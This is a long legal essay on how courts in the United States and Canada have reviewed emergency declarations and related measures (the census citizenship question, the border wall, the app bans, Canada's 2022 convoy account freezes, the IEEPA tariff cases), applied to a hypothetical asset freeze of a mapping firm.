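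The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) that Ross could ask about citizenship and that the evidence before him supported his choice. Five justices nevertheless found that his explanation "seems to have been contrived". Roberts wrote that a new secretary may arrive with policy goals and that agencies often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. But voting rights was the only reason Ross had given, and it did not explain his decision. Roberts thought that Furman had allowed the questioning too early but that the 12,000 pages later justified it. Gavoor and Platt (2020, *Administrative Law Review*) trace the result to the rule in *Overton Park*.

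Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision as pretextual, and he was right. The Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019), which supported the government's side, took up the same point. But the decision was narrower than it may seem, because nobody had to establish Ross's real motive. Furman had found that the challengers failed to prove discrimination, and they still won by showing that the official explanation was untrue.

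The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, which could in theory have tried again with an honest reason. That is the usual remedy for a false explanation, because the defect is in the explanation. Here it was enough to stop the question, because the government had said it needed to finalize the census form by the end of June, and the ruling came on 27 June. The administration gave up on the question two weeks later. In an asset freeze, delay would hurt the owner rather than the government, because the owner's money may stay blocked while OFAC writes a new explanation.

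### The same judge, two results

Roberts wrote both opinions, so the difference cannot be explained by one judge trusting the executive more than another. The statutes don't explain much of it either. The Census Act also appears to grant broad discretion, since it tells the Secretary to conduct the census "in such form and content as he may determine", but the Court still held that judges could review what he did.

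Who made the decision mattered more. Ross ran an agency, so the APA required him to give his actual reason. The APA did not cover Trump, and the constitutional test the Court used for the entry ban required only a plausible lawful reason, whether or not it was his actual one. Ross's reason might well have passed that test, since better data on citizens could help to enforce voting rights. The subject also mattered, because the Court has long left the admission of foreigners largely to the other branches, while a census is a domestic matter.

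The challengers also had very different evidence. Those in the census case read the officials' emails, while those challenging the entry ban never saw even the 17-page report and had to rely on speeches, interviews and tweets. The secrecy did not hurt the government's case, because Roberts counted the review in the ban's favour even though the challengers could not test it.

An asset freeze has elements of both cases. Courts would review OFAC's designation of Marlin Survey, the mapping firm from the earlier example, under the rule applied to Ross. They would review the President's claim about the cables as deferentially as in *Trump v. Hawaii*, or perhaps not at all.

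### The border wall

The clearest public hint that an emergency was doubtful came in February 2019. Trump had asked Congress for nearly $6 billion to build a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress gave him about $1.4 billion. He signed the budget and declared a national emergency at the border on the same day. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed it both times, according to The Texas Tribune's *President Trump can't use $3.6 billion in military funds for border wall* (2020).

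The $3.6 billion was military construction money, which a law known as section 2808 lets the Defense Department redirect in an emergency that requires the armed forces. The redirected money must go to military construction that supports those forces. The administration also used section 284, which funds support for efforts against drug smuggling and does not require an emergency, so even a ruling that the emergency was fictitious would not have stopped all the building.

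El Paso County in Texas sued with a local group, the Border Network for Human Rights. In October 2019 a federal judge there held that the proclamation was unlawful. According to *El Paso County and the Border Network for Human Rights Urge Appeals* (2020), a statement from Protect Democracy, which represented the county, he reasoned that the President had tried to override Congress's refusal to pay for more wall. The ruling came closer than any other to striking down the declaration, but the judge based it on the budget law, not on whether there was a crisis at the border.

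An appeals court suspended the judge's injunction in January 2020 and reversed him that December by two votes to one. Chief Judge Owen (2020) wrote that neither the county nor the group had standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The county had claimed a loss of general tax revenue, but Justia's summary of the ruling, *El Paso County v. Trump* (2020), notes that the court did not count such a loss as an injury when it follows only indirectly from federal policy. In the census case, by contrast, states could sue because an undercount would cost them federal grants.

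The Sierra Club, an environmental group whose members visited the border lands, got further. In July 2019 the Supreme Court allowed construction with money moved for the drug-smuggling programme, because the group probably had no right to enforce the spending law. But in October 2020 the group won its separate case about section 2808 in the appeals court in San Francisco. Chief Judge Sidney Thomas held for the majority that section 2808 did not authorize the eleven wall projects, because they were not military construction and the troops did not need them (Thomas and Collins, 2020). Judge Collins dissented. The majority did not have to decide whether there was an emergency.

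Judge Trevor McFadden, in Washington, did face that question in April 2020, in a suit by another environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity. He held that it was a political question. President Biden ended the emergency in January 2021, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether it was genuine.

A company whose account the government has frozen could easily establish standing, because it has lost access to its money. The Justice Department would therefore lose the standing defence that it put first in its Supreme Court brief against El Paso, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2020). It could still rely on McFadden's ruling. Trump's remark that he did not need to declare an emergency did not win the case for any challenger, though it looks like an admission.

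### WeChat, TikTok and Xiaomi

In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned short-video app TikTok and against WeChat, a Chinese-owned app that many Chinese Americans use to talk to relatives in China. He relied on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology. The Commerce Department then drew up bans that would have removed both apps from American app stores and later made them unusable.

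WeChat's users sued in San Francisco, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban in September, the day before it was due to start. She accepted that China's conduct raised serious security concerns. But she reasoned that closing the app would cut off a whole community's main means of communication, so the First Amendment barred the government from restricting much more speech than necessary. The government had offered very little evidence that a complete ban would address the danger, and it had milder options, such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

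TikTok won under IEEPA's exceptions for personal communications and information, which a President may not regulate "directly or indirectly". The government said it was only regulating business deals between TikTok and other companies. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington held that the purpose and effect of stopping those deals would be to stop the videos and messages. He blocked the ban on new downloads in September and the rest in December, when he added that the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily by ignoring obvious alternatives. In a Pennsylvania case brought by people who made videos for TikTok, Judge Wendy Beetlestone also relied on the exception for information, and remarked that the government had described the danger in hypothetical terms.

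TikTok had also alleged bad faith, pointing out that Trump had demanded a share of the price for the Treasury if an American company bought the app. That demand had no obvious link to security. Nichols did not need to decide whether it was a sign of pretext, and none of the three judges ruled that the emergency was unfounded. Their reasoning would give little help to most people with frozen accounts, because it covered material such as messages and films, not bank balances. It could help if the freeze shut down a publisher or a messaging service.

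Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, challenged the evidence against it. In January 2021, in the last week of Trump's term, the Defense Department listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company". Under an IEEPA order of November 2020, the listing barred Americans from buying its shares. The department's two main reasons were that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and that its founder had received an award from a Chinese ministry for his services to socialism.

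Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March 2021 after reviewing it under the APA. He noted that 5G and artificial intelligence were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that the ministry had given the same award to more than 500 people, including the heads of a company that makes infant formula. Neither fact showed that the Chinese military controlled Xiaomi. He also doubted that much national security was at stake, because the department had hardly used its power to list such companies for almost twenty years and then made a flurry of listings at the end of the administration. In May the department agreed to remove Xiaomi. (Anthropic, an American AI company, would challenge security findings of its own in 2026.)

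Contreras did not call the listing a pretext, and he did not disturb the emergency behind the November order. But Xiaomi won under the same standard by which the Muslim charities of the 2000s had mostly lost. The government had used FBI informants and classified files against the charities, while its case against Xiaomi rested on an award and a business plan. Deferential review can catch a careless listing, but a government that listed a company for a hidden reason would lose this way only if it had also been careless.

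### Evidence that could win a freeze case

Suppose Marlin's owner has paid for advertisements against the President, and the President has called him a traitor on television. After *Trump v. Hawaii*, the broadcast would do little to undermine the emergency finding. A court might consider it, but would then ask whether a legitimate concern about undersea cables could also explain the order.

OFAC's emails would be stronger evidence. If they showed an official asking for a reason to list Marlin weeks before anyone mentioned cables, they would resemble the evidence against Ross, and Marlin would not have to prove that the advertisements were the cause. But to get them, Marlin would need an early sign that OFAC's file was incomplete, such as a memo that contradicts the official account. Without one, the judge would probably confine the case to the documents OFAC had chosen to hand over, some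 of which only the judge could read.

The search might also lead to the White House. In *Cheney v. United States District Court* (2004), a dispute over an energy task force's records, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially careful about ordering the President's closest advisers to produce documents. If the plan to punish Marlin began with the President and OFAC carried it out, the most revealing emails would be the hardest to obtain. OFAC's file might contain only an instruction to look into the firm, followed by a competent report on the dangers of seabed maps.

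## 2022 to 2026: Canada's account freezes and the courts that rejected the emergency

In February 2022 the Canadian government declared an emergency over a protest, and banks froze about 257 accounts without a court order. Two courts later ruled that the government had lacked reasonable grounds for the declaration. None of the American challenges described so far produced such a ruling against a President's emergency declaration. The Canadian government has appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which agreed in October 2026 to hear the case.

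### The convoy

The protest began over a rule requiring cross-border truck drivers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 from 15 January 2022. A convoy left British Columbia a week later and reached Ottawa on 28 January with hundreds of vehicles and thousands of protesters. They blocked the streets around Parliament, sounded their horns, and said they would stay until governments dropped every pandemic mandate. Residents reported harassment and assaults. The police were badly outnumbered, and on 2 February their chief said "there may not be a policing solution".

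Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the busiest, the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit. Police cleared the bridge on 13 February, two days after a court ordered the protesters to leave. The federal police (the RCMP) arrested eleven people at Coutts, Alberta, on 14 February and seized 14 firearms, body armour and a large supply of ammunition. Four were charged with conspiracy to commit murder.

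That same day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government proclaimed a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act of 1988. It gave five grounds. Two were that the blockades were connected to threats or acts of serious violence and that unrest might grow. The other three were economic: damage to the economy, to relations with trading partners and to the supply of essential goods.

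### How banks knew whose accounts to freeze

On 15 February the government banned gatherings likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or movement, interfering with critical infrastructure, or supporting serious violence. It also banned travelling to them and giving money or goods to help them. A separate Economic Order, the Government of Canada's *SOR 2022 22* (2022), made anyone who did these things, even indirectly, a "designated person". It required banks to stop dealing in any property, "wherever situated", that such a person owned or controlled.

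Each bank had to work out for itself which customers fitted the description, because no office decided who was designated, as OFAC does in the United States. The RCMP gave banks information about some 57 people and entities, drawn from its own investigations and those of the Ontario and Ottawa police. But banks had no formal lists and sometimes relied on news reports and the internet, according to *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers* (Jain, 2026). If a bank froze an account by mistake, the customer had no procedure for challenging the decision.

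Police arrested 196 people in Ottawa between 17 and 21 February and towed 115 vehicles. By 22 February the RCMP was telling banks that it no longer believed the people it had named were breaking the rules. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February, nine days after declaring it. The government credits its emergency measures with ending the protest, which is plausible, but the freezes coincided with a large police operation, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

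### What Cabinet had to believe

Canada's previous emergency law, the War Measures Act, made a proclamation "conclusive evidence" that war, invasion or insurrection existed. This was in effect Justice Story's rule from *Martin v. Mott*, and it left courts with almost nothing to review.

When Parliament replaced that law, the government's first draft would have let Cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament changed this to require a belief "on reasonable grounds". The minister responsible, Perrin Beatty, said the change would give people who objected to a declaration "the ability to take us to court". The legislative record of the NEA and IEEPA contains no statement about court review as direct as Beatty's.

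For a public order emergency, Cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- There is a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the law that governs the country's intelligence service, CSIS. The relevant part of the definition covers activities that support threats or acts of "serious violence" against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose.
- The threat amounts to a national emergency, which means an urgent, critical and temporary situation. It must either seriously endanger Canadians and exceed what a province can handle, or seriously threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty, security and territory.
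- No other Canadian law can deal with it effectively.

### Getting the case heard

Four groups of challengers sued within days of the freezes. The government later asked the Federal Court to dismiss the cases as moot because it had revoked the emergency. The challengers agreed that no live dispute remained. Justice Mosley decided to hear the cases anyway, because both sides were still ready to argue, they had already assembled the evidence, and a government might use the Act again without knowing its limits.

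Two of the protesters, Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, could sue because banks had frozen their accounts. The judge also allowed the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation to sue in the public interest. He did not allow Kristen Nagle, a nurse, to sue, partly because her accounts had never been frozen.

The challengers then had to find out what Cabinet had known. At first the government listed only the proclamation, the two sets of emergency rules and the formal orders approving them, and withheld its other records as Cabinet secrets. It later handed over redacted minutes. The public inquiry that the Act requires after every emergency was a better source. Ministers and officials testified there under oath, and the challengers asked to use some of that evidence in court.

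The government argued that documents seen only by Cabinet did not count because Cabinet had not made the decision. The power formally belongs to the Governor in Council, meaning the Governor General acting on ministers' advice. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). It called the idea of a separate decision by the Governor in Council a "fiction" and held that courts can review Cabinet's decisions. If the government had won this point, the judges would have seen little more than the published orders, the official explanation and certificates of secrecy.

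Canadian courts applied the same reasonableness standard to Cabinet that they apply to other officials. Canadian law has no equivalent of the *Franklin v. Massachusetts* rule, which shields the President from APA review.

### The threat assessment that never arrived

Mosley ruled against the government in *Canadian Frontline Nurses v. Canada* (2024), and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision two years later. Both courts accepted that Cabinet deserves wide latitude in deciding whether to declare an emergency, but they held that it has that latitude only once the Act's conditions are met, and that those conditions are objective.

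Even so, the judges asked whether Cabinet had acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat, not whether the threat had existed. Those grounds required what Mosley called "compelling and credible information". An honest mistake could pass this test. If Marlin Survey were a Canadian firm, and Cabinet had a detailed and credible report that saboteurs were cutting the cables, the declaration might survive even after the dredging crew confessed. It would probably fail if Cabinet had only a rumour.

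CSIS never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada within the statutory definition, but its director supported the decision to use the Act. Everyone in the case agreed that Cabinet could rely on other sources, but it had little else to rely on. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who had assisted one of the challengers, quotes the appeal judges' account of 14 February. The Clerk of the Privy Council, the government's most senior civil servant, asked for another threat assessment. In her memo recommending an emergency declaration, she told Trudeau that "a more detailed threat assessment" was coming separately. She later testified that no such written assessment had been provided.

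The judges did not suggest that she meant to mislead Trudeau. But he approved the emergency without the document that could have rebutted CSIS, and the court counted that against the government.

The court also found "very little hard evidence" of serious violence or threats of it, except at Coutts, where police had already made arrests under ordinary criminal law. The rest of the government's explanation relied mostly on economic harm, predictions and vague reports from unnamed sources. The government argued that blocking vital infrastructure could itself be serious violence against property. The judges disagreed, because that reading would let a government declare an emergency over protesters who blocked a pipeline or a railway. For violence against people, they required a threat of at least bodily harm.

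This definition probably decided the case. Mosley wrote that the government's reasons would have been enough if Parliament had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined. The two sides largely agreed about what had happened in the streets and at the border, and neither court found that the government had invented facts or hidden its real motive. The rulings therefore show that judges can hold a government to a statutory definition, but they are weaker evidence of how judges would handle a dispute over whether an event took place.

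### Whether ordinary law was enough

Most premiers had told Trudeau before the proclamation that their provinces did not need the Act. Mosley agreed, except in Ottawa, where he accepted that the situation had exceeded Ontario's capacity. By 14 February police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge, and traffic was moving again at two other Ontario crossings. But the proclamation declared an emergency "throughout Canada", which he called an overstatement of what the government knew.

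The head of the RCMP also had doubts. She wrote in an email to the public safety minister's chief of staff on 13 and 14 February that the police had not yet exhausted their available tools. She later testified that she had been unable to present this view, or the police plan for Ottawa, when ministers met on 13 February. The challengers learned both facts through the inquiry.

The government said it needed emergency powers partly because tow-truck operators refused to move the trucks. Mosley could not see why Ontario had not compelled them under its own laws. The appeals court likewise thought Ottawa was short of police officers, not legal powers. It asked why the army could not have helped. The government later answered that soldiers lacked the right training and equipment, but the court gave this little weight because Cabinet had not supplied evidence of it.

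### The freezes and the right to privacy

Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, and Mosley held that the Economic Order violated both protections. He found that freezing an account was a seizure, because most people who could not use their money would say the government had taken it, and that making banks give the police customers' financial details was a search. An RCMP superintendent confirmed under cross-examination that officers needed only a "bare belief" that someone was involved.

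The appeals court upheld only part of this. It held that the freezing itself did not violate section 8, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument*, filed with the Supreme Court in March 2026. Jain describes the whole scheme as a violation, but the Federal Court of Appeal's own summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), refers only to the searches. Banks had to report any property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person, and police needed no warrant. The order did not require anyone to notify customers or provide a way to have the disclosure reviewed.

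In the KindHearts case, Judge Carr went further and held that an American freeze was itself a seizure that required a warrant. The Canadian account holders successfully challenged the emergency, which KindHearts had not done in its case, but they had less success challenging the freeze. If Cabinet had met the conditions for declaring an emergency, a similar freeze with tighter rules on sharing information might have been lawful.

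Another weakness of the freezes was that they applied to anyone who took part in a banned gathering, so someone who stood quietly with a sign outside Parliament could lose access to their savings. Both courts held that the ban violated freedom of expression because it criminalized peaceful protesters as well as disruptive ones.

### The inquiry that reached the opposite conclusion

Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, concluded in his February 2023 report that "the very high threshold for invocation was met". He had heard 76 witnesses, including Trudeau and eight other ministers, and received more than 85,000 documents. He also thought the freezes were a proportionate way to persuade protesters to leave without force.

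Rouleau's conclusion deserves weight because he had much more evidence than the judges did. But his task was to examine how the emergency came about, and he acknowledged that his opinion on the law would not bind the courts. He also read the Act more loosely than the judges, who thought the CSIS definition had narrowed the meaning of words such as "threat" and "serious". Rouleau thought those words left room for reasonable disagreement.

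### The government's appeal

The Attorney General of Canada argued in its application to the Supreme Court that the lower courts had used hindsight to replace Cabinet's judgment with their own. Mosley's ruling gave this argument some support. He admitted at the end that he had at first leaned towards finding the decision reasonable, and that he "may have agreed" that the Act was necessary if he had been in the room. The appeal judges said that ministers can make an understandable decision that is still unlawful.

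The hindsight argument is only partly convincing, because by 14 February Cabinet already had CSIS's view and the Ambassador Bridge was clear. But Jain reports that the appeals court treated the Coutts blockade as dealt with before the proclamation, although the crossing did not reopen until the next day and ministers could not have been certain that it would.

The government has a better argument about the burden of proof. In Canadian law, the person challenging a decision must show that it was unreasonable, but the appeals court wrote that the decision-maker had to establish that its decision was reasonable. Administrative Law Matters defends the result, arguing that courts may fault a government for not seeking more information when it could have. This reasoning applies well to the missing threat assessment but less well to the option of using the army, since ministers in a crisis cannot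 document every option they reject.

The Attorney General of Canada also objected that under the appeals court's reading, protesters could block every port and cut off food and medicine without committing "serious violence". The judges had largely accepted that economic harm fell outside the definition. Mosley suggested that a definition written to restrain an intelligence service might be a poor test for emergencies, but said only Parliament could change it.

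The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the appeal, along with cross-appeals by the two civil liberties groups. The registrar set the timetable six days later, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The government must file its notice of appeal by 23 November and its main arguments by 1 February 2027. The last written arguments from outside parties are due on 10 May 2027. The court has not yet set a hearing date.

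### Nine days and 23 months

The lawsuits did not get anyone their money back sooner. Nagle filed the first one on 17 February 2022, two days after the Economic Order took effect. By the time the court heard her request to suspend the measures, on 25 February, the government had already revoked them. Mosley ruled about 23 months after the freezes began, and the appeals court ruled nearly four years after they began. A Supreme Court decision will probably come more than five years after the freezes began.

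The rulings set limits for the next government that considers using the Act, unless the Supreme Court reverses them. They also show why a challenger would need an early order suspending a freeze. If the Canadian government had kept the accounts frozen and no judge had suspended the freeze before the final ruling, a firm like Marlin would have had to survive 23 months without its money, and longer if the court suspended its ruling during the appeal.

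## 2025 and 2026: the tariff cases

While the Canadian convoy cases were on appeal, importers in the United States challenged tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. They won at every level, and the Supreme Court ruled ten months after the first complaint. Early in the litigation, judges had to decide whether they could review a President's claim that there was an unusual and extraordinary threat. The Supreme Court decided the case on the meaning of the word "regulate" and left the question about the threat unanswered.

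### Drugs and trade deficits

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border over cartels, traffickers and illegal drugs. On 1 February he extended it to Canada and China, which he accused of failing to stop the drug trade, and ordered tariffs of 25 per cent on goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on goods from China. On 3 February he postponed the Canadian and Mexican tariffs for a month, because both governments had taken "immediate steps" against the problem. In March he raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 20 per cent.

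President Trump declared the second emergency on 2 April 2025, over "large and persistent" trade deficits. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later summary of his order, he blamed these deficits for hollowing out American manufacturing and weakening supply chains. He put a tariff of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every country and set rates of up to 50 per cent for 57 of them. A week later he suspended the higher rates for every country except China. China's rate under this order rose from 34 to 125 per cent within days, then fell to 10 per cent in May.

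Both findings rested on true facts, unlike the false report of sabotage in the Marlin Survey example. Drugs cross the border, and the United States imports more goods than it exports. The disagreement was about whether those facts met IEEPA's conditions. A challenger could accept every figure in the trade order and still argue that a deficit the President called persistent was not "unusual and extraordinary". The 1977 House report on IEEPA supported that argument by distinguishing emergencies from "normal, ongoing problems".

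The government replied that no court could question the President's claim to be dealing with such a threat. It called this a political question, because judges had no workable standard for assessing a threat and would first have to make a policy choice. But the challengers had also argued that IEEPA would be unconstitutional if it gave the President unlimited power over tariffs. In response, the government cited the requirement of an unusual and extraordinary threat as one of the statute's limits on the President, even though it denied that any court could enforce that requirement.

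Five small businesses sued on 14 April 2025, and twelve states followed on 23 April. The lead business, V.O.S. Selections, imports wine through the port of New York. Another, Terry Precision Cycling, had already paid $25,000 in unplanned tariffs and expected to pay about $250,000 by the end of the year. MicroKits could not order parts from China at the new rates and said it might go out of business. Because of such losses, the plaintiffs easily showed standing, unlike El Paso County in the border wall case.

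### What the trade court was willing to review

The businesses sued in the U.S. Court of International Trade, a specialist court in New York that handles customs disputes. It ruled 44 days later, on 28 May 2025. In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, the court unanimously struck down both sets of tariffs and rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the conditions in section 1701.

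The three judges thought they could apply the phrase "unusual and extraordinary threat" much as they apply other imprecise phrases in trade law. Anti-dumping duties, for example, depend on a finding that imports have injured an American industry or threaten it with "material injury". Courts interpret those words when they review the findings, even though the subject touches on foreign affairs. This partly answers Judge Garrity, who had found no workable standard for judging the threat from Nicaragua. But in anti-dumping cases, a commission studies prices and sales before making its findings, and judges can review its report. An IEEPA finding may come with only a few paragraphs in an executive order.

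The U.S. Court of International Trade's best argument was based on the text. Section 1701 does not say that the President "finds" or "determines" the threat, so the court held that it was unlike the law in *Martin v. Mott*, which left the facts to the President's opinion. The judges accepted that the NEA might leave the facts to the President, since it requires only that the President declare an emergency, but IEEPA also requires a threat and a measure that deals with it.

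That distinction is weaker than the judges suggested. Justice Story applied his rule to a militia law that did not expressly leave the question of invasion to the President, and a judge could likewise apply it to section 1701.

The judges also relied on Justice Jackson's categories from *Youngstown*, reasoning that if courts had to accept the President's own view that he had met the statute's conditions, every action would fall into the category where his power is greatest. The government answered that section 1701 would still matter, because the President had to apply it faithfully and Congress could use it when reviewing his emergencies. The judges asked what would happen if he did not. They saw no reason for Congress to have to pass a second law, probably over a veto, to enforce limits it had already enacted.

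The U.S. Court of International Trade claimed this power but used it cautiously. It said it would not ask whether a threat was worth dealing with, or "review the bona fides of a declaration", meaning whether the President had made it in good faith. It took that phrase from *Yoshida*, the 1975 case on President Nixon's import surcharge. The states had confirmed that they were not challenging the declarations under the NEA. The court struck down the worldwide tariffs for another reason, so it never decided whether trade deficits were an unusual and extraordinary threat.

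Both sides in Marlin's case could therefore quote the ruling. Marlin would cite the statement that section 1701 depends on "factors that the court retains the power to review", and would say it was disputing whether the saboteurs existed, not the President's good faith. The government would answer that a judge cannot find the threat imaginary without casting doubt on the declaration. Marlin's reading is closer to what the judges wrote, but their case did not involve a false event.

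### Whether pressure "deals with" a threat

The trade court struck down the worldwide tariffs mainly because they had no limit on rate or duration. It thought reading IEEPA to allow unlimited tariffs would make the statute an unconstitutional transfer of Congress's power. It also noted that Congress had provided, in Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, a narrower power for this kind of problem.

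The U.S. Court of International Trade's reasoning on the drug tariffs matters more for freezes, because it concerned the link between a measure and the declared threat. IEEPA lets a President act only to "deal with" that threat. The court took the phrase to require a direct link, as when a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. A tariff on lawful Canadian goods does not intercept drugs or arrest smugglers. The government's lawyer said at the hearing that the aim was to "tariff-pressure other countries to change bad behaviors", which the judges treated as close to a concession. They reasoned that if pressure were enough, a President could justify any measure against anyone as leverage, and the ban on using IEEPA for "any other purpose" would have no effect.

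The government also suggested that the tariffs would deter smugglers from hiding drugs in lawful shipments. The judges rejected this argument because the President's orders did not mention it. The orders described a general failure by foreign governments to stop trafficking, so the measures had to deal with that failure. A company with a frozen account could use this part of the ruling if government lawyers defended the freeze by citing a threat that was not in the signed order. The ruling would not help much if the original order already described a threat that matched the company.

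The requirement of a direct link is harder to defend, because sanctions often work by pressure. President Carter's freeze of Iranian assets did not directly free the hostages at the embassy, but in *Dames & Moore* the Supreme Court valued the frozen money as a "bargaining chip". The trade court cited that case on another point but did not discuss this passage. Under the trade court's test, the government could still freeze money that would otherwise buy explosives, but it might struggle to defend freezing a businessman's account in the hope that he would influence his government.

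Some of the judges who later heard the case criticised the ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court, quoted the "bargaining chip" passage and argued that tariffs can also persuade allies and partners to change their behaviour. He described the tariffs Trump put on India in August 2025 for importing Russian oil. Trump reduced them in February 2026 because, according to the government, India had promised to stop. The example suggests that pressure can work, but it does not fully address the trade court's reasoning. That court had said it was judging only whether Congress had allowed the use of leverage, not whether it was wise or effective.

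A defender of the trade court could also distinguish the Iranian freeze from the drug tariffs. Carter froze the property of the government that was refusing to free the hostages, while the tariffs fell on American companies importing unrelated goods. A test based on that difference would allow most sanctions but not pressure on bystanders. The judges worded their ruling more broadly, which made it easier to attack.

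### The appeals court

The trade court cancelled the tariffs for everyone, not just the plaintiffs, because the Constitution requires import duties to be uniform throughout the country. The government appealed the same day, and the appeals court suspended the order the next day, so the tariffs stayed in force.

On 29 August 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the ruling by seven votes to four in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025). All but one of its active judges took part, instead of the usual panel of three. The majority held that the power to "regulate" imports did not cover these tariffs, which it called "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of the seven would also have held that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs at all. Either view made both sets of tariffs unlawful, so the result no longer depended on whether they dealt with the declared threats.

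Judge Richard Taranto wrote for the four dissenters, who thought IEEPA authorized the tariffs. He called the statute an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority" in foreign affairs. In his view, Congress wanted a President to have flexible tools for the threats "specified in a declared national emergency", and had shown this by requiring unusually full reports in return. Everyone agreed that the President could ban imports, and Taranto saw a tariff as a milder version of a ban. Kavanaugh later relied heavily on his opinion.

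That wording comes close to defining the threat as whatever the President has specified. The reports offer limited protection against a false claim of a threat, because the President writes them. In the Nicaragua case, Judge Breyer checked only that they were complete. Congress can investigate what the reports say, but the President could veto any attempt to end the emergency.

### Six votes against the tariffs

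The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case on 5 November 2025 and ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The case is named after Learning Resources, one of two small businesses that had sued separately in Washington, but the justices ordered that suit dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. They upheld the judgment that V.O.S. and the states had won. A company challenging a freeze on its bank account would not be contesting a tariff, so it would probably start in an ordinary district court, as the Muslim charities did.

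Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA did not give the President power to impose tariffs. Section 1702 lists nine things a President may do with foreign-owned property, and taxing it is not among them. When Congress grants power over duties, it usually mentions them explicitly and limits their size and duration. The statute also lets a President "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the word could hardly include taxation. No earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs. Roberts did not think Congress had adopted the reading of "regulate" in *Yoshida*, because one narrow decision by a specialist appeals court had not settled the word's meaning.

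He described the task as deciding "only" whether the power to regulate importation includes a power to impose tariffs. The majority could answer that without asking whether either emergency was genuine. In summarizing the facts, it said that Trump had declared two emergencies and "deemed" the threats unusual and extraordinary, but it did not say whether they were.

### What the justices said about the emergency

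Roberts came closest to the issue in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. He wrote that, on the government's view, a President could gain an unlimited power to tax imports by declaring an emergency, "which the Government asserts is unreviewable", and that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could then restrain him. Roberts did not say whether the assertion was correct, but he used it as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted such a power through vague wording.

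The government's claim that courts could not review the finding therefore counted against it, because it gave judges more reason to read the power narrowly. Roberts also quoted Jackson's warning that emergencies can provide a "ready pretext for usurpation" of Congress's powers. But he did not accuse Trump of acting on a pretext or suggest that courts should look for one.

Gorsuch wrote separately, mostly about how his colleagues had treated broad statutes in earlier cases. He noted that IEEPA "applies only during declared national emergencies" involving threats to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, and that it makes the President personally responsible for responding. He did not say in that passage who decides whether those conditions exist.

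Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way. She objected to letting the President set a tariff of any size for any length of time "on only his own say-so". Her objection was to the extent of the power and does not commit her to reviewing the facts behind an emergency declaration. Justice Jackson would also have relied on the committee reports from the 1970s to show that Congress had not meant to allow tariffs.

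In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that the Constitution lets Congress delegate control of foreign trade. As part of that argument, he wrote that IEEPA grants its powers "on conditions satisfied here", but he did not explain how he knew they were satisfied. He could have meant that he had judged the threats for himself, or only that the President had made the necessary declarations. The second is more likely, because Thomas's view in *Trump v. Hawaii* was that the entry statute set no limits a court could enforce.

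Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, joined by Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito. He said the policy arguments about tariffs were not for judges and that the "sole legal question" was whether tariffs are a way to regulate importation. But he wrote that IEEPA "is not a blank check". The first limit he listed was that a measure must deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. The others were the one-year default limit on emergencies, the exempted categories of goods and the reports to Congress. A challenger can quote him as treating the threat requirement as a real limit, though he did not say a court could enforce it.

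Kavanaugh also observed that the executive accepted the courts' final word, "in justiciable cases", on whether Congress had authorized the tariffs. A case is justiciable if it is suitable for a court to decide. Given that qualification, the government can still argue that a dispute over whether a threat exists is not justiciable.

He thought Roberts had exaggerated Congress's weakness, since either house can refuse to approve the money an administration needs to carry out its policy. Congress had done this to stop transfers of detainees from Guantánamo Bay and to cut off aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. His point is fair for programmes that need a lot of public money, but withholding money works poorly against a freeze, because private banks carry out most of it at their own expense. If Congress cut OFAC's budget, the accounts would stay frozen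 and fewer officials would be available to issue licences.

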